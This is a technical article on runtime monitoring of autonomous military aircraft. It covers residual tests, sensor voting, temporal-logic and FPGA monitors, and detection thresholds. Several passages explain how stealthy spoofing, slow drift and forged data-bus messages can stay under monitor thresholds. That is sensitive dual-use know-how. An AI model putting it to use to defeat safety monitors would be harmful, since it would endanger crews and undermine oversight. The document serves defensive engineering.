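# Runtime monitoring of autonomous military aircraft: detecting failing equipment, corrupted sensor data and tampered software

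## What has to be checked on an aircraft that flies itself

Runtime monitoring means checking a machine while it operates. On a military aircraft that flies itself, the checks run on board, many times a second, and cover the equipment, the data it produces and the software that acts on the data. Aircraft have carried some form of monitor for decades, mostly to catch worn parts and broken sensors. The task has grown because a trained neural network may now make decisions that pilots used to make, and because adversaries interfere with the signals and programs on which those decisions depend. The software that decides how the aircraft manoeuvres and carries out its mission is usually called the autonomy agent, whether or not it contains a neural network.

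### The aircraft in late 2026

VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model) is an American programme that turns standard F-16 fighters into test aircraft for autonomy agents. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that the first flights, in June 2026, showed that the jets flew safely with the added equipment, and that an agent controlled one in the air in July. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force's partner in the programme, reports that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot can use one switch to hand control to the agent and take it back.

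According to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), the six aircraft each have an auto-throttle that lets the agent set the thrust, while the F-16's flight-control computer still moves the control surfaces. The added hardware is meant to keep the agent within its limits and within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads that the airframe can bear. A pilot is always in the cockpit and can start or stop individual algorithms in flight.

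Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared tracking pod to steer the X-62A VISTA towards another aircraft in real time. The X-62A is an older, heavily modified F-16 with its own safety system. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) counts 27 such intercepts in eight flights against a T-38 trainer, and notes that earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. Simulations include haze, glare or deception only if somebody programs them in, so the April flights were closer to the conditions in which monitoring matters.

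Uncrewed aircraft are also being tested. General Atomics' YFQ-42A fighter first flew in August 2025, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). It is a prototype for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drone wingmen whose trials continued in autumn 2026.

### From sensor to control surface

A monitor has to watch the path that a reading takes through the aircraft. One example is air pressure, which the aircraft uses to calculate its altitude. A port in the aircraft's skin admits outside air, and a transducer converts the pressure into an electrical value. A data bus, the shared cable that links the onboard computers and devices, carries the value to the computer that keeps the state estimate, a running calculation of the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude (the way it points). The autonomy agent reads the altitude from the state estimate and decides,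 say, to climb. The flight-control computer converts that command into angles for the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail, and actuators move them. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls, which changes the next reading. Because the path is a loop, an error at one step reaches all the others, where it looks like ordinary input.

| Step | What can fail by accident | What the environment can disturb | What an adversary can alter |
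|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Ageing transducer, blocked port | Ice, heat, vibration | Signals that reach the sensor from outside; parts, during manufacture or maintenance |
| Data bus | Broken connector, dead terminal | Lightning, electrical interference | Messages, through an added device or a compromised one |
| State estimate | Programming error, wrong figure for weight or sensor noise | Gusts that the prediction leaves out | Readings, shaped so that they agree with the prediction |
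| Autonomy agent | Situation missing from the training data | Unfamiliar light, weather or terrain | Images or signals that mislead the network; the network itself |
| Flight control | Design error in the control software | Radiation that flips a bit in memory | Firmware, the code stored inside a device |
| Control surface | Jammed actuator, hydraulic leak | Ice, bird strike | Commands to the actuator |

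Sensors that depend on outside signals are the easiest for an adversary to attack, since interfering with them requires no access to the aircraft. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, distinguish jamming, which overwhelms a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable, from spoofing, which feeds a sensor a false but plausible signal. Jamming is easy to notice because the receiver's data stop or turn to noise, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps producing plausible data. Satellite-navigation receivers are vulnerable to both, while a barometer is much harder to interfere with from a distance.

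The designers of the aircraft's data bus protected it thoroughly against accidents but not at all against attackers. The F-16 and the F-35 both use MIL-STD-1553, a standard the US Department of Defense published in 1973. *AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. One device, the bus controller, starts every exchange. It polls up to 31 remote terminals in an order set by the avionics designer, and polls those that operate the control surfaces more often than those with less urgent work. The bus has a duplicate in case the first line fails. Each 20-bit word ends in a parity bit that exposes a single flipped bit, and a terminal normally answers a command with a word that gives its status.

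None of this establishes who sent a message. Every device on the bus receives every transmission, and a device using another's address can send a message with the right format and a correct parity bit. Levy and colleagues judge that ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware scanners are also unsuited to the bus, because they use computing time and because many of the older systems attached to the bus cannot be modified.

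### Predict, compare, correct

No sensor measures motion perfectly, so the computer has to combine what it can calculate with what the sensors report. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which repeats a short cycle: predict the next reading, compare the prediction with the actual reading, and correct the state estimate by part of the difference. That difference is the residual. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026)

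 defines it the same way, as the observed measurement minus the predicted one, and pairs it with a covariance, a figure for how large the residual should normally be.

Suppose, for example, that an aircraft is climbing at 5 metres per second and that the filter's last estimate of its altitude was 1,000.0 metres. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts 1,000.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.3 metres. The barometer, whose readings scatter by about 0.6 metres, reads 1,001.1 metres, so the residual is 0.6 metres. The filter adds a fraction of this residual to its prediction. The fraction is the square of the prediction's error divided by the sum of the squares of both errors, or 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. The corrected estimate is therefore 1,000.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1,000.62 metres. With a more precise barometer, the fraction would be larger.

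The residual also serves as an alarm signal. In the example, its square divided by the expected 0.45 is 0.8. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, 95 per cent of ordinary readings give a value below 3.84, which corresponds to a residual of about 1.3 metres. With a threshold of 3.84, the monitor would raise no alarm in the example, but a barometer fault that produced a residual of 3 metres would score 20 and trigger one at once. The example takes its barometer noise and time step from *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), a simulation study of a drone. The study applies the same test to sensors that measure several quantities together, with a threshold of 7.81 for a laser ranging sensor that gives three position values and 12.59 for a satellite-navigation receiver that gives three positions and three velocities.

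Both of those thresholds allow a false alarm on one test in twenty. That rate is unremarkable in a simulation, but at ten tests a second it would mean about 1,800 false alarms per flight hour from each sensor. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a false-alarm rate is per test or per flight hour. To reduce the barometer monitor's false alarms to one in a thousand flight hours, a designer would have to raise the limit on the residual from 1.3 to about 3.7 metres, and the 3-metre fault would then most likely go undetected. The designer can instead have the monitor wait for several suspicious residuals before raising the alarm, but this lengthens the time to detection, which is the delay between the start of a fault or attack and the alarm.

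Slow errors are even harder to detect. If the barometer in the example drifts upwards by one centimetre per reading, because a port is partly blocked or somebody has interfered with the instrument, the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual. The residual therefore settles at 5 centimetres, where each correction equals the drift. After a minute the altitude estimate is almost 6 metres wrong, but the residual is still 5 centimetres. Without another source of altitude, the alarm will go off only by chance. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same pattern in work on drones, where detectors based on residuals respond well to an abrupt offset but raise no alarm for a long time under slow drift.

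In a stealthy attack, an adversary deliberately keeps interference small or slow enough to stay within a monitor's thresholds. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* traces the idea to research on power grids, where suitably structured false data corrupted the state estimate and still passed the residual tests. In a review of monitors that compare measurements with a model, *UAV-SEAD* (2026) states that these methods assume large deviations indicate faults. That assumption is reasonable, but a small residual does not rule out a fault, because it shows only that the reading and the prediction agree.

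### Healthy equipment, true data, approved software

An assessor has to check separately whether the equipment is healthy, whether the data is true, and whether the software is the approved software. Self-tests and wear measurements help with the first question, comparisons of sensor readings with each other and with physical laws help with the second, and cryptographic checks of the program code help with the third. A good answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to another, and recent accidents show how much the answers can differ.

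On 28 January 2025 an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, water in the hydraulic fluid froze and kept the nose landing gear from retracting properly. While the pilot tried to centre the nose gear, ice formed inside the main landing gear struts, and they no longer extended fully. All the valid weight-on-wheels sensors, which detect whether the aircraft is on the ground, then indicated that it was. The flight-control software switched to its rules for ground operation while the aircraft was still in the air, and the aircraft became uncontrollable, forcing the pilot to eject.

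The sensors responded correctly to the state of the struts, but the landing gear had failed, so the data was false. The software acted on that data even though no one had altered its code. Having several sensors did not help because the same ice affected all their readings. Duplicate sensors protect against errors that arise separately, but an aircraft needs a different kind of measurement to protect against a common cause. In this case, a measurement of height above the ground would have contradicted the strut readings.

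Data can also be corrupted inside a computer. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 in cruise pitched down without a command for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). Daniels reports that 22 people had minor injuries and describes the suspected mechanism, a single-event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit in a memory cell or processor register. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* reports that the aircraft had the newest software for its elevator and aileron computer, and that going back to the previous version removes the risk. The US investigation was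 still open when Daniels wrote, so investigators had not yet confirmed Airbus's finding. If Airbus is right, an approved update made an airliner more vulnerable to radiation, and testing the hardware before or after the event would have shown no fault.

Approved software can also be wrong. The YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, without injuries, and General Atomics attributes the loss to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvres and had been used on only about 43 flights, whereas the company's standard autopilot had been used on close to 700,000 (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). A check that the program code was unaltered would have passed, because the aircraft was running the software that the engineers had released. A residual monitor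 might have detected the error, but not if it used weight and balance figures from the same calculation.

Altered software is also dangerous because it can falsify the evidence used to check the equipment and the sensor data. A compromised computer can send false readings over the bus and report that it is working normally. The check for tampering therefore has to rely on something that the suspect software cannot change.

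### What the checking loses without a pilot

The VENOM pilot also serves as a monitor. A pilot can look out of the window and feel an unexpected roll, which provides evidence that does not come through the aircraft's sensors or bus. A pilot also knows things that residuals do not show, such as that mechanics replaced a part yesterday or that the flight is nearing a border where jamming is common. The switch lets the pilot act on a suspicion without first proving it.

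Without that pilot, the aircraft needs a second kind of sensor to check its readings against the outside world, and software to determine whether an odd reading comes from weather, a fault or an attack. It also needs a simple, trusted controller, which engineers call the recovery function, to fly it once the monitor has rejected the agent. An operator on the ground can only partly replace the pilot, because the operator's screen shows what the aircraft transmits. If the aircraft has its position wrong, the screen will show the same wrong position.

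A pilot is an imperfect model for a runtime monitor. The inner ear misleads pilots in cloud, and a pilot would not feel the slow altitude drift in the example above. The Eielson pilot ran several checklists and held a conference call with engineers, but the aircraft was still lost. A switch like VENOM's would not have saved it, because such a switch disconnects the autonomy agent and the problem was in the flight-control rules underneath. The pilot's view out of the window will also become less useful as the tests progress. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI and combat beyond visual range as the next step. At that distance, even a pilot on board can observe the target only through sensors and data links.

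### What the defender must assume

Every monitoring design depends on a threat model, which defines what the adversary knows, what the adversary can reach and which parts remain trustworthy. It is prudent to assume that the adversary knows the design, because aircraft serve for decades, crash in foreign territory and are handled by many suppliers. A monitor that depends on secret thresholds will therefore not stay effective for long.

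The sources support fairly pessimistic assumptions about what an adversary can reach. Anyone with a transmitter can interfere with radio signals. Shrestha and colleagues also list supply-chain tampering, altered firmware and malicious code among the ways to compromise a drone. They describe a virus that infected the systems for Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. It arrived on removable drives, recorded pilots' keystrokes and survived repeated attempts to remove it. An adversary may therefore control ground equipment as well. Levy and colleagues assume an adversary who can listen to traffic on the bus, learn its patterns and send messages with the bus controller's powers, through a device either attached at a maintenance connector or already on board.

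The defender must also plan for losing contact with the ground. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo et al., 2025) treats attacks on the link between a drone and its command centre, from eavesdropping to jamming, as a separate class. The link may fail at the moment of attack, so the aircraft has to carry out every essential check on board and respond to an alarm without waiting for an operator's consent. However, a lost link is weak evidence of an attack, since terrain or a broken antenna can also cut it.

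Some parts have to remain trusted because every check needs a starting point. These are usually the monitor, the recovery function, the wiring that connects them to the control surfaces, and a root of trust, which is a small piece of hardware or code that the system trusts without checking and from which the other checks begin. Keeping these parts small makes it practical to examine them exhaustively, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

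The harder assumption is that at least one sensor measurement is true. A monitor that works by comparison needs one, and an adversary who could falsify all of them consistently would leave no residual. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* assumes that the adversary can corrupt two of the drone's four sensors, satellite navigation and laser ranging, but not the barometer or the motion sensors. This is plausible because the first two take in signals from outside and the others are harder to influence at a distance. The assumption does not cover an adversary who has reached the data bus, where readings from all four may travel over the same cable.

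## Monitoring the health of the aircraft and its computers

Health monitoring begins with simple checks and adds more demanding ones to catch the faults that the simple ones miss. A device first tests itself. Other equipment then checks that the device's messages arrive on time, compares its readings with those of duplicate devices, and tracks slow changes that point to wear. Engineers designed all of these checks to catch accidental faults, so they work best when faults are independent of each other.

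### Self-tests and heartbeats

A built-in test is a check that a device runs on itself. When powered on, a flight computer typically writes patterns to its memory and reads them back, recalculates a checksum of its stored program and measures its supply voltages. In flight, it repeats the tests that do not interrupt its work. On the ground, mechanics can run longer tests, such as moving every control surface through its full travel.

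The device sends the result of its self-test along with its data. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) presents a design, developed with funding from the Indian space agency, in which every reading consists of a measured value and a health flag that is either good or bad. A good flag is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the test covers only the failures that its designer thought of, and the part that runs the test may itself have failed. A self-test also cannot reveal that a working sensor is measuring the wrong thing, as happened with the frozen landing gear at Eielson.

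In a timing check, a computer sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, and a watchdog timer on a second device raises an alarm if the message is late. Sensor data that arrives regularly can also serve as a heartbeat. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, describe a monitor for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They wrote the monitor's rules in RTLola, a language made for writing such rules. Once a second, one rule counts the satellite-navigation updates from the past three seconds and raises an alarm if there are fewer than ten.

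In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues applied the same language at Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. One of their rules checks that message numbers increase by one each time, which exposes lost and repeated messages. Another requires a remote-control computer to switch to the secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one.

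A device can send its data on time and still send wrong data. In one DLR experiment, people pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected satellite signals caused errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in the reported speed. When the researchers replayed the recording, the monitor's update-rate rule raised no alarms, but its other checks on the receiver raised 113.

### A vote among three sensors

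Designers catch wrong values by installing several units that measure the same quantity and adding a voter. The NASA memorandum *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) defines voters as algorithms that compare redundant signals, isolate the bad ones and output a single good value.

Suppose an aircraft has three altimeters, each accurate to within 5 metres when healthy. Two healthy altimeters can differ by at most 10 metres, when one reads 5 metres high and the other 5 metres low. A larger difference, which AP and colleagues call a miscomparison, means that at least one of the two is faulty.

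| Situation | A (m) | B (m) | C (m) | Differences A–B, A–C, B–C (m) | Outcome of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All healthy | 1,002 | 998 | 1,001 | 4, 1, 3 | Accepts all three |
| C reads 30 m too high | 1,002 | 998 | 1,031 | 4, 29, 33 | Rejects C |
| B and C read 30 m too high | 1,002 | 1,028 | 1,031 | 26, 29, 3 | Rejects A, the only correct one |
| All read 30 m too high | 1,032 | 1,028 | 1,031 | 4, 1, 3 | Accepts all three |

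In the second row, C disagrees with A and B, which agree with each other. If only one altimeter can fail at a time, C must be the faulty one. Because radiation or vibration can spoil a single reading, the voter isolates C only after a set number of consecutive bad readings. With ten readings a second and a limit of five, that takes half a second. If C was the altimeter in use, the voter can meanwhile repeat C's last good value, with a note of its age, so that the flight controls do not switch sensors over a momentary error.

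Smaller errors can go undetected. If C reads 15 metres high while A and B each read 5 metres high, no pair differs by more than 10 metres, and three working units could give the same readings if the aircraft were 10 metres higher. AP and colleagues show that no voter can avoid this problem. They used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their voter catches every error larger than three times the noise bound, as long as enough units are working.

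After the voter has isolated C, a difference between A and B shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. The built-in test then becomes useful again, because if A reports itself as bad and only one unit can fail at a time, the aircraft can keep using B. The Space Shuttle's designers relied on the same combination. Its four main computers voted in critical phases of flight, and after two failures the remaining two used comparison and self-tests to survive a third.

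All this reasoning depends on the designer's assumed limit on simultaneous faults. In the last row of the table, a single cause has raised all three readings by 30 metres. The differences between them are the same as in the healthy case, so the voter detects nothing. The third row is worse, because the majority outvotes the only correct altimeter. Either result could come from ice over the pressure ports, an error in software that the altimeters share, or an adversary who can alter messages on the data bus.

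Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* makes the same point about majority votes and describes one remedy, checking how a reading changes as well as whether it matches its duplicates. Boeing's enhanced system for the 737 MAX monitors the vanes that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The vanes should respond when the nose rises at take-off, and respond differently as the aircraft accelerates. If a vane does not respond as expected, the software can block its data before other systems use it. This check can detect two vanes jammed in the same position, which comparing their readings would miss.

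### Predicting wear

Wear prediction estimates when a fault will occur, whereas self-tests, heartbeats and votes detect one that has already occurred. The monitor tracks a quantity that changes as a part ages, such as the vibration of a bearing, the current that a motor draws or the time an actuator needs to reach a commanded position. It then extrapolates the trend to the limit at which mechanics must replace the part. If a bearing's vibration has risen from 2 to 3 millimetres per second in 100 flight hours and the limit is 4.5, a straight-line extrapolation reaches the limit after another 150 hours.

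That figure is probably optimistic, since wear tends to speed up. The model also has to compare readings taken in similar flight conditions, because a bearing vibrates more in a hard turn than in cruise. A useful prediction is therefore a range of dates, used mainly to decide whether an aircraft should start a mission.

Mechanical wear may also first show up as an alarm about the aircraft's estimated position. According to *UAV-SEAD*, worn or unbalanced propellers shake the motion sensors, and the resulting errors accumulate when the computer adds up accelerations to obtain speed and position. The public drone datasets that *UAV-SEAD* reviews are of little use for predicting wear, because the researchers who recorded propeller faults chipped or bent the blades themselves. Those flights show how damage affects the sensors, but not how fast an intact blade wears.

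### From a health rule to a running monitor

A health rule starts as a plain sentence, such as "If the altitude sources disagree by more than 30 metres for 2 seconds, raise an alarm." In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues recommend translating the rule into a formal language and having a tool generate the monitor from it, instead of coding the monitor by hand. Handwritten timers and threads are easy to get wrong and hard for a reviewer to match to the requirement.

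One such language is temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", and ♢[0, 2 s] means "at some moment within the next two seconds". If h₁ and h₂ are the two altitudes, the rule becomes:

□ ♢[0, 2 s] ( |h₁ − h₂| ≤ 30 m )

The formula requires the two altitudes to return to within 30 metres of each other within two seconds whenever they differ by more. The monitor raises the alarm when the formula becomes false. To check this, it needs to store only how long the disagreement has lasted. The table shows readings taken twice a second.

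| Time (s) | Barometer (m) | Satellite navigation (m) | Difference (m) | Time above the limit (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1,000 | 1,012 | 12 | – | No alarm |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 1,036 | 35 | 0.0 | Timer starts |
| 1.0 | 1,002 | 1,040 | 38 | 0.5 | No alarm |
| 1.5 | 1,003 | 1,029 | 26 | – | Timer resets |
| 2.0 | 1,004 | 1,036 | 32 | 0.0 | Timer starts |
| 2.5 | 1,005 | 1,041 | 36 | 0.5 | No alarm |
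| 3.0 | 1,006 | 1,044 | 38 | 1.0 | No alarm |
| 3.5 | 1,007 | 1,046 | 39 | 1.5 | No alarm |
| 4.0 | 1,008 | 1,049 | 41 | 2.0 | Alarm |

The first disagreement ends in time and causes no alarm, while the second lasts the full two seconds and raises one. Detection therefore takes at least two seconds. A good reading also resets the timer, so one every two seconds is enough to prevent the alarm indefinitely. The superARTIS monitor's rule on satellite reception avoids this weakness. It raises an alarm if the receiver reports fewer than nine satellites more than twelve times in five seconds, and a few good readings in between do not reset the count.

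Without the time limit in the formula, the rule would require only that the altitudes agree again eventually, and no finite flight could violate it.

RTLola expresses rules as calculations on streams of data, an approach that *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) introduces step by step. Sensor readings form the input streams, equations turn them into output streams such as a difference or a one-minute average, and a trigger raises an alarm when a condition on a stream is true. An RTLola rule can therefore include the calculation for a condition such as "the difference is at most 30 metres", which has to be done outside the formula in temporal logic because temporal logic works with statements that are true or false.

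A rule written precisely in a formal language can still be wrong. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) gives an example rule that raises an alarm when a drone's altitude changes by more than 10 between two readings. The first reading has no earlier reading to compare with, so the rule compares it with zero. If the altimeter gives height above sea level and the drone starts from an airfield at 300 metres, the alarm will go off immediately.

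*Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, contains a more serious error. A collision avoidance standard allows a bearing error of at most 0.8 degrees for traffic more than 14 nautical miles away. In the RTLola version as printed, the formula is true when the error exceeds 0.8 degrees, and the trigger fires when the formula is false. A monitor generated from it would raise alarms about acceptable bearings and ignore bad ones. Tools can guarantee that a monitor matches its formula, but only tests and human review can show that the formula expresses the requirement correctly.

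Sensor noise also makes the monitor's verdict less certain. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) extends RTLola to calculate with ranges of possible values. The extension divides a sensor's error into an offset that stays the same for the whole flight and a random part that changes with every reading. Suppose that together these make the altitude difference uncertain by 10 metres either way. The 32-metre difference at 2.0 seconds could then be anywhere from 22 to 42 metres, and 60 per cent of that range lies above the limit. If the rule required more than 65 per cent, the share used in the paper's warehouse robot example, that reading would not count towards the alarm. The alarm would then come half a second later if the disagreement continued.

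Their method can also recheck a recording after the journey, when memory and time are less scarce. In the robot example, each position was acceptable by itself, but one required the fixed offset to be positive and a later one contradicted this. Rechecking the recording therefore revealed a violation that the live monitor had missed. Rechecking an aircraft's recordings between missions could reveal a badly calibrated sensor.

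### A monitor on its own chip

If a monitor runs on the flight computer, it hangs when the computer hangs, and anyone who can alter the flight software may be able to alter the monitor too. The monitor can also take up processor time that the flight controls need. DLR's earlier monitor was exposed to these risks because no hardware separated it from flight control, as *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) reports.

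For superARTIS, the researchers translated the RTLola rules into circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure after it is made. The chip shares no memory or processor time with the control software. The tools calculate before the flight how much memory, logic and power the rules will need, so the monitor cannot run out of memory in the air. Each of the three sets of rules needed about 600 bytes of memory or less and at most 2.1 watts of power. However, the rules that keep the aircraft inside a twelve-sided permitted area used 71 per cent of the chip's logic. A large military aircraft with thousands of signals would need a bigger chip or a careful choice of rules.

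The monitor received its data from the aircraft's logger, which avoided extra traffic on the data bus. The results in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* come from recordings of earlier flights, replayed through the same type of computer that the helicopter carries. The monitor detected all twelve boundary crossings. The Volocopter project flew RTLola monitors on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms. The monitor sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station and had no control over the drone.

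Engineers at Virginia Tech built a monitor that can take control of a drone from its software. They write each rule in temporal logic and turn it into a separate circuit on an FPGA, where the circuits run in parallel. If the drone approaches a boundary without slowing enough, the monitor overrides the software and makes the drone hover or land. Virginia Tech's *Playing by the rules* lists the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, among the sponsors. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software* (2019) describes a demonstration on an off-the-shelf drone that needed no physical changes. A later thesis, *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations*, used the method to confine a drone to a three-dimensional cage and checked the finished circuits with model checking, an automated search for any sequence of events that breaks a rule.

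Hacking the drone's software would not alter the monitors' circuits, and Virginia Tech states that the monitors would remain effective. However, a monitor may share its sensors with the software it supervises, in which case a false satellite position would cause errors in both. The monitor also receives a position only once a second, in which time a drone might travel 15 metres and a jet 250 metres. A fast aircraft would therefore need more frequent readings or much wider margins.

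A separate chip does not lower the standard of proof either. Torens and colleagues explain that a monitor may allow engineers to develop the complex function less rigorously, but the monitor must then meet the highest level of assurance that the function would have required.

### How often ordinary flights look wrong

Most small drones cannot carry three of every sensor, so researchers have looked for ways to compare sensors of different kinds. For *Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones*, Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech (2024) recorded 30 flights, about 17 hours in all, of a military quadcopter, the Aero Sentinel G2. Their program learns from normal flights which readings tend to change together. In flight, it looks for a sensor that freezes, drifts or jumps, then checks whether related sensors are behaving as they did when the same pattern appeared in normal flights.

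The best version detected 98 per cent of the faults and raised a false alarm in 0.03 per cent of time windows. With non-overlapping ten-second windows, that is one false alarm about every nine flight hours. The researchers inserted simulated faults because the recordings contained no real ones. The simulated drifts followed the steepest slope on record for each sensor, which makes them much easier to detect than the slow drift of a partly blocked pressure port.

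*UAV-SEAD*, released in February 2026, supplies the real anomalies that were missing. It contains 1,396 flight logs from research quadcopters, covering more than 52 hours of flight with no injected faults. Experts examined the logs for signs that the aircraft's estimate of its own motion was wrong, and sorted the anomalies into four classes.

| Class | Flights | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| External position | 197 | Poor light or fast manoeuvres that defeat camera-based positioning |
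| Altitude | 78 | Pressure changes, reflective surfaces under a distance sensor |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | Vibration, shifted weight, voltage drops |
| Global position | 41 | Weak or reflected satellite signals |

The experts found nothing wrong in 900 flights, or 64 per cent. (The paper prints 71.91 per cent next to this number, but that is a share of flying time.) Another 355 flights, about a quarter, had at least one anomaly from the table, and 141 looked abnormal in ways the experts could not classify. Most anomalies were brief, and together they made up 4.84 per cent of the flying time. In one case, thrust and the distance sensor both showed that the drone was changing height, but the altitude estimate stayed constant because the Kalman filter had rejected the correct readings as outliers.

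These rates do not apply directly to large military aircraft. The quadcopters were custom-built, some were still in development, and they flew mainly indoors, where they relied on cameras and laser scanners to determine their position. The average flight lasted little more than two minutes. A mature aircraft with better sensors should have far fewer anomalies per hour, although it flies for much longer.

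Even so, the rate of innocent anomalies affects how an operator should interpret an alarm. Suppose an adversary attacks one flight in a thousand, and a monitor flags every attack and every innocent anomaly. At the quadcopters' rate, the monitor would flag about 254 innocent flights for each attack. Even if innocent anomalies were a hundred times rarer, they would still outnumber attacks by more than two to one.

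## Checking motion sensors against the physics of flight

An aircraft's motion follows from its mass and the forces on it, so a monitor can use these to calculate what the motion sensors should report. These sensors are in the inertial measurement unit (IMU), where accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure how fast the aircraft is rotating. Flight control depends on them continuously, and a small drone with badly wrong gyroscope readings crashes within seconds. The monitor therefore has to react quickly. Tighter alarm limits speed up detection but also cause more false alarms, which would make a rare attack easy to miss. How far a designer can avoid this trade-off depends on the statistical test and the source of the prediction it uses.

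### Two tests on a residual

The altimeter example, in which the monitor divided a squared residual by its expected size, was a simple case of the chi-square test. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the general form for a sensor that measures several quantities at once:

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k), with an alarm if z(k) > α

Here r(k) is the list of residuals at test number k, Σ is the covariance matrix that describes their normal scatter, and α is the threshold. If the sensor gives a position on two axes, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to z = (r₁² + r₂²) ÷ σ², which is the squared distance between the measured and predicted positions in units of σ².

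The chi-square test has no memory. A residual just below the limit causes no alarm, and neither do a thousand of them in a row. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small errors that persist:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − b), with an alarm if S(k) > h

The sum starts at zero. Each test adds the new residual and subtracts a fixed allowance b, so that the sum tends to fall back towards zero when the residuals contain only ordinary noise. With b at 1.5 metres, residuals of 4, −1, 5 and 3 metres take the sum to 2.5, 0, 3.5 and 5 metres. The sum resets to zero after an alarm. It responds only to positive errors, so the monitor needs a second sum, with the sign of the residual reversed, to detect negative ones.

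### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a monitor tests a two-axis position five times a second, and the residual on each axis has a standard deviation of 3 metres. For two axes, the chance that ordinary noise exceeds a chi-square threshold α is e^(−α/2). A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per test therefore requires a threshold of 9.21, which corresponds to a residual of 9.1 metres. At 18,000 tests per flight hour, this monitor would raise about 180 false alarms an hour.

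A more tolerable rate is one false alarm in 1,000 flight hours, or one in 18 million tests. The threshold is then 2 × ln(18,000,000) ≈ 33.4, and the monitor accepts any single residual up to 3 × √33.4 ≈ 17 metres.

For the CUSUM, no exact formula links the threshold to the false-alarm rate, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is good enough for design work. It gives the average number of tests before an alarm as

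N = (e^(−2Δc) + 2Δc − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

where Δ is the lasting shift in the residual minus the allowance b, and c is the threshold h plus 1.166, all in standard deviations. Take a single sum on one axis, with b at half a standard deviation. Without any shift, Δ is −0.5, and N reaches 18 million when h is about 14.9 standard deviations, or 45 metres. If the residual then shifts by 3 metres and stays there, Δ becomes +0.5 and N falls to 30 tests, which take 6 seconds.

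The table compares the two tests at the same false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 hours. The times are averages, calculated assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and that each residual is independent of the one before.

| Lasting shift in the residual on one axis | Chi-square, threshold 33.4 | CUSUM, b = 1.5 m, h = 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 240 hours | 51 s |
| 3 m | 25 hours | 6 s |
| 6 m | 24 minutes | 2.1 s |
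| 9 m | 51 s | 1.3 s |
| 18 m | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |

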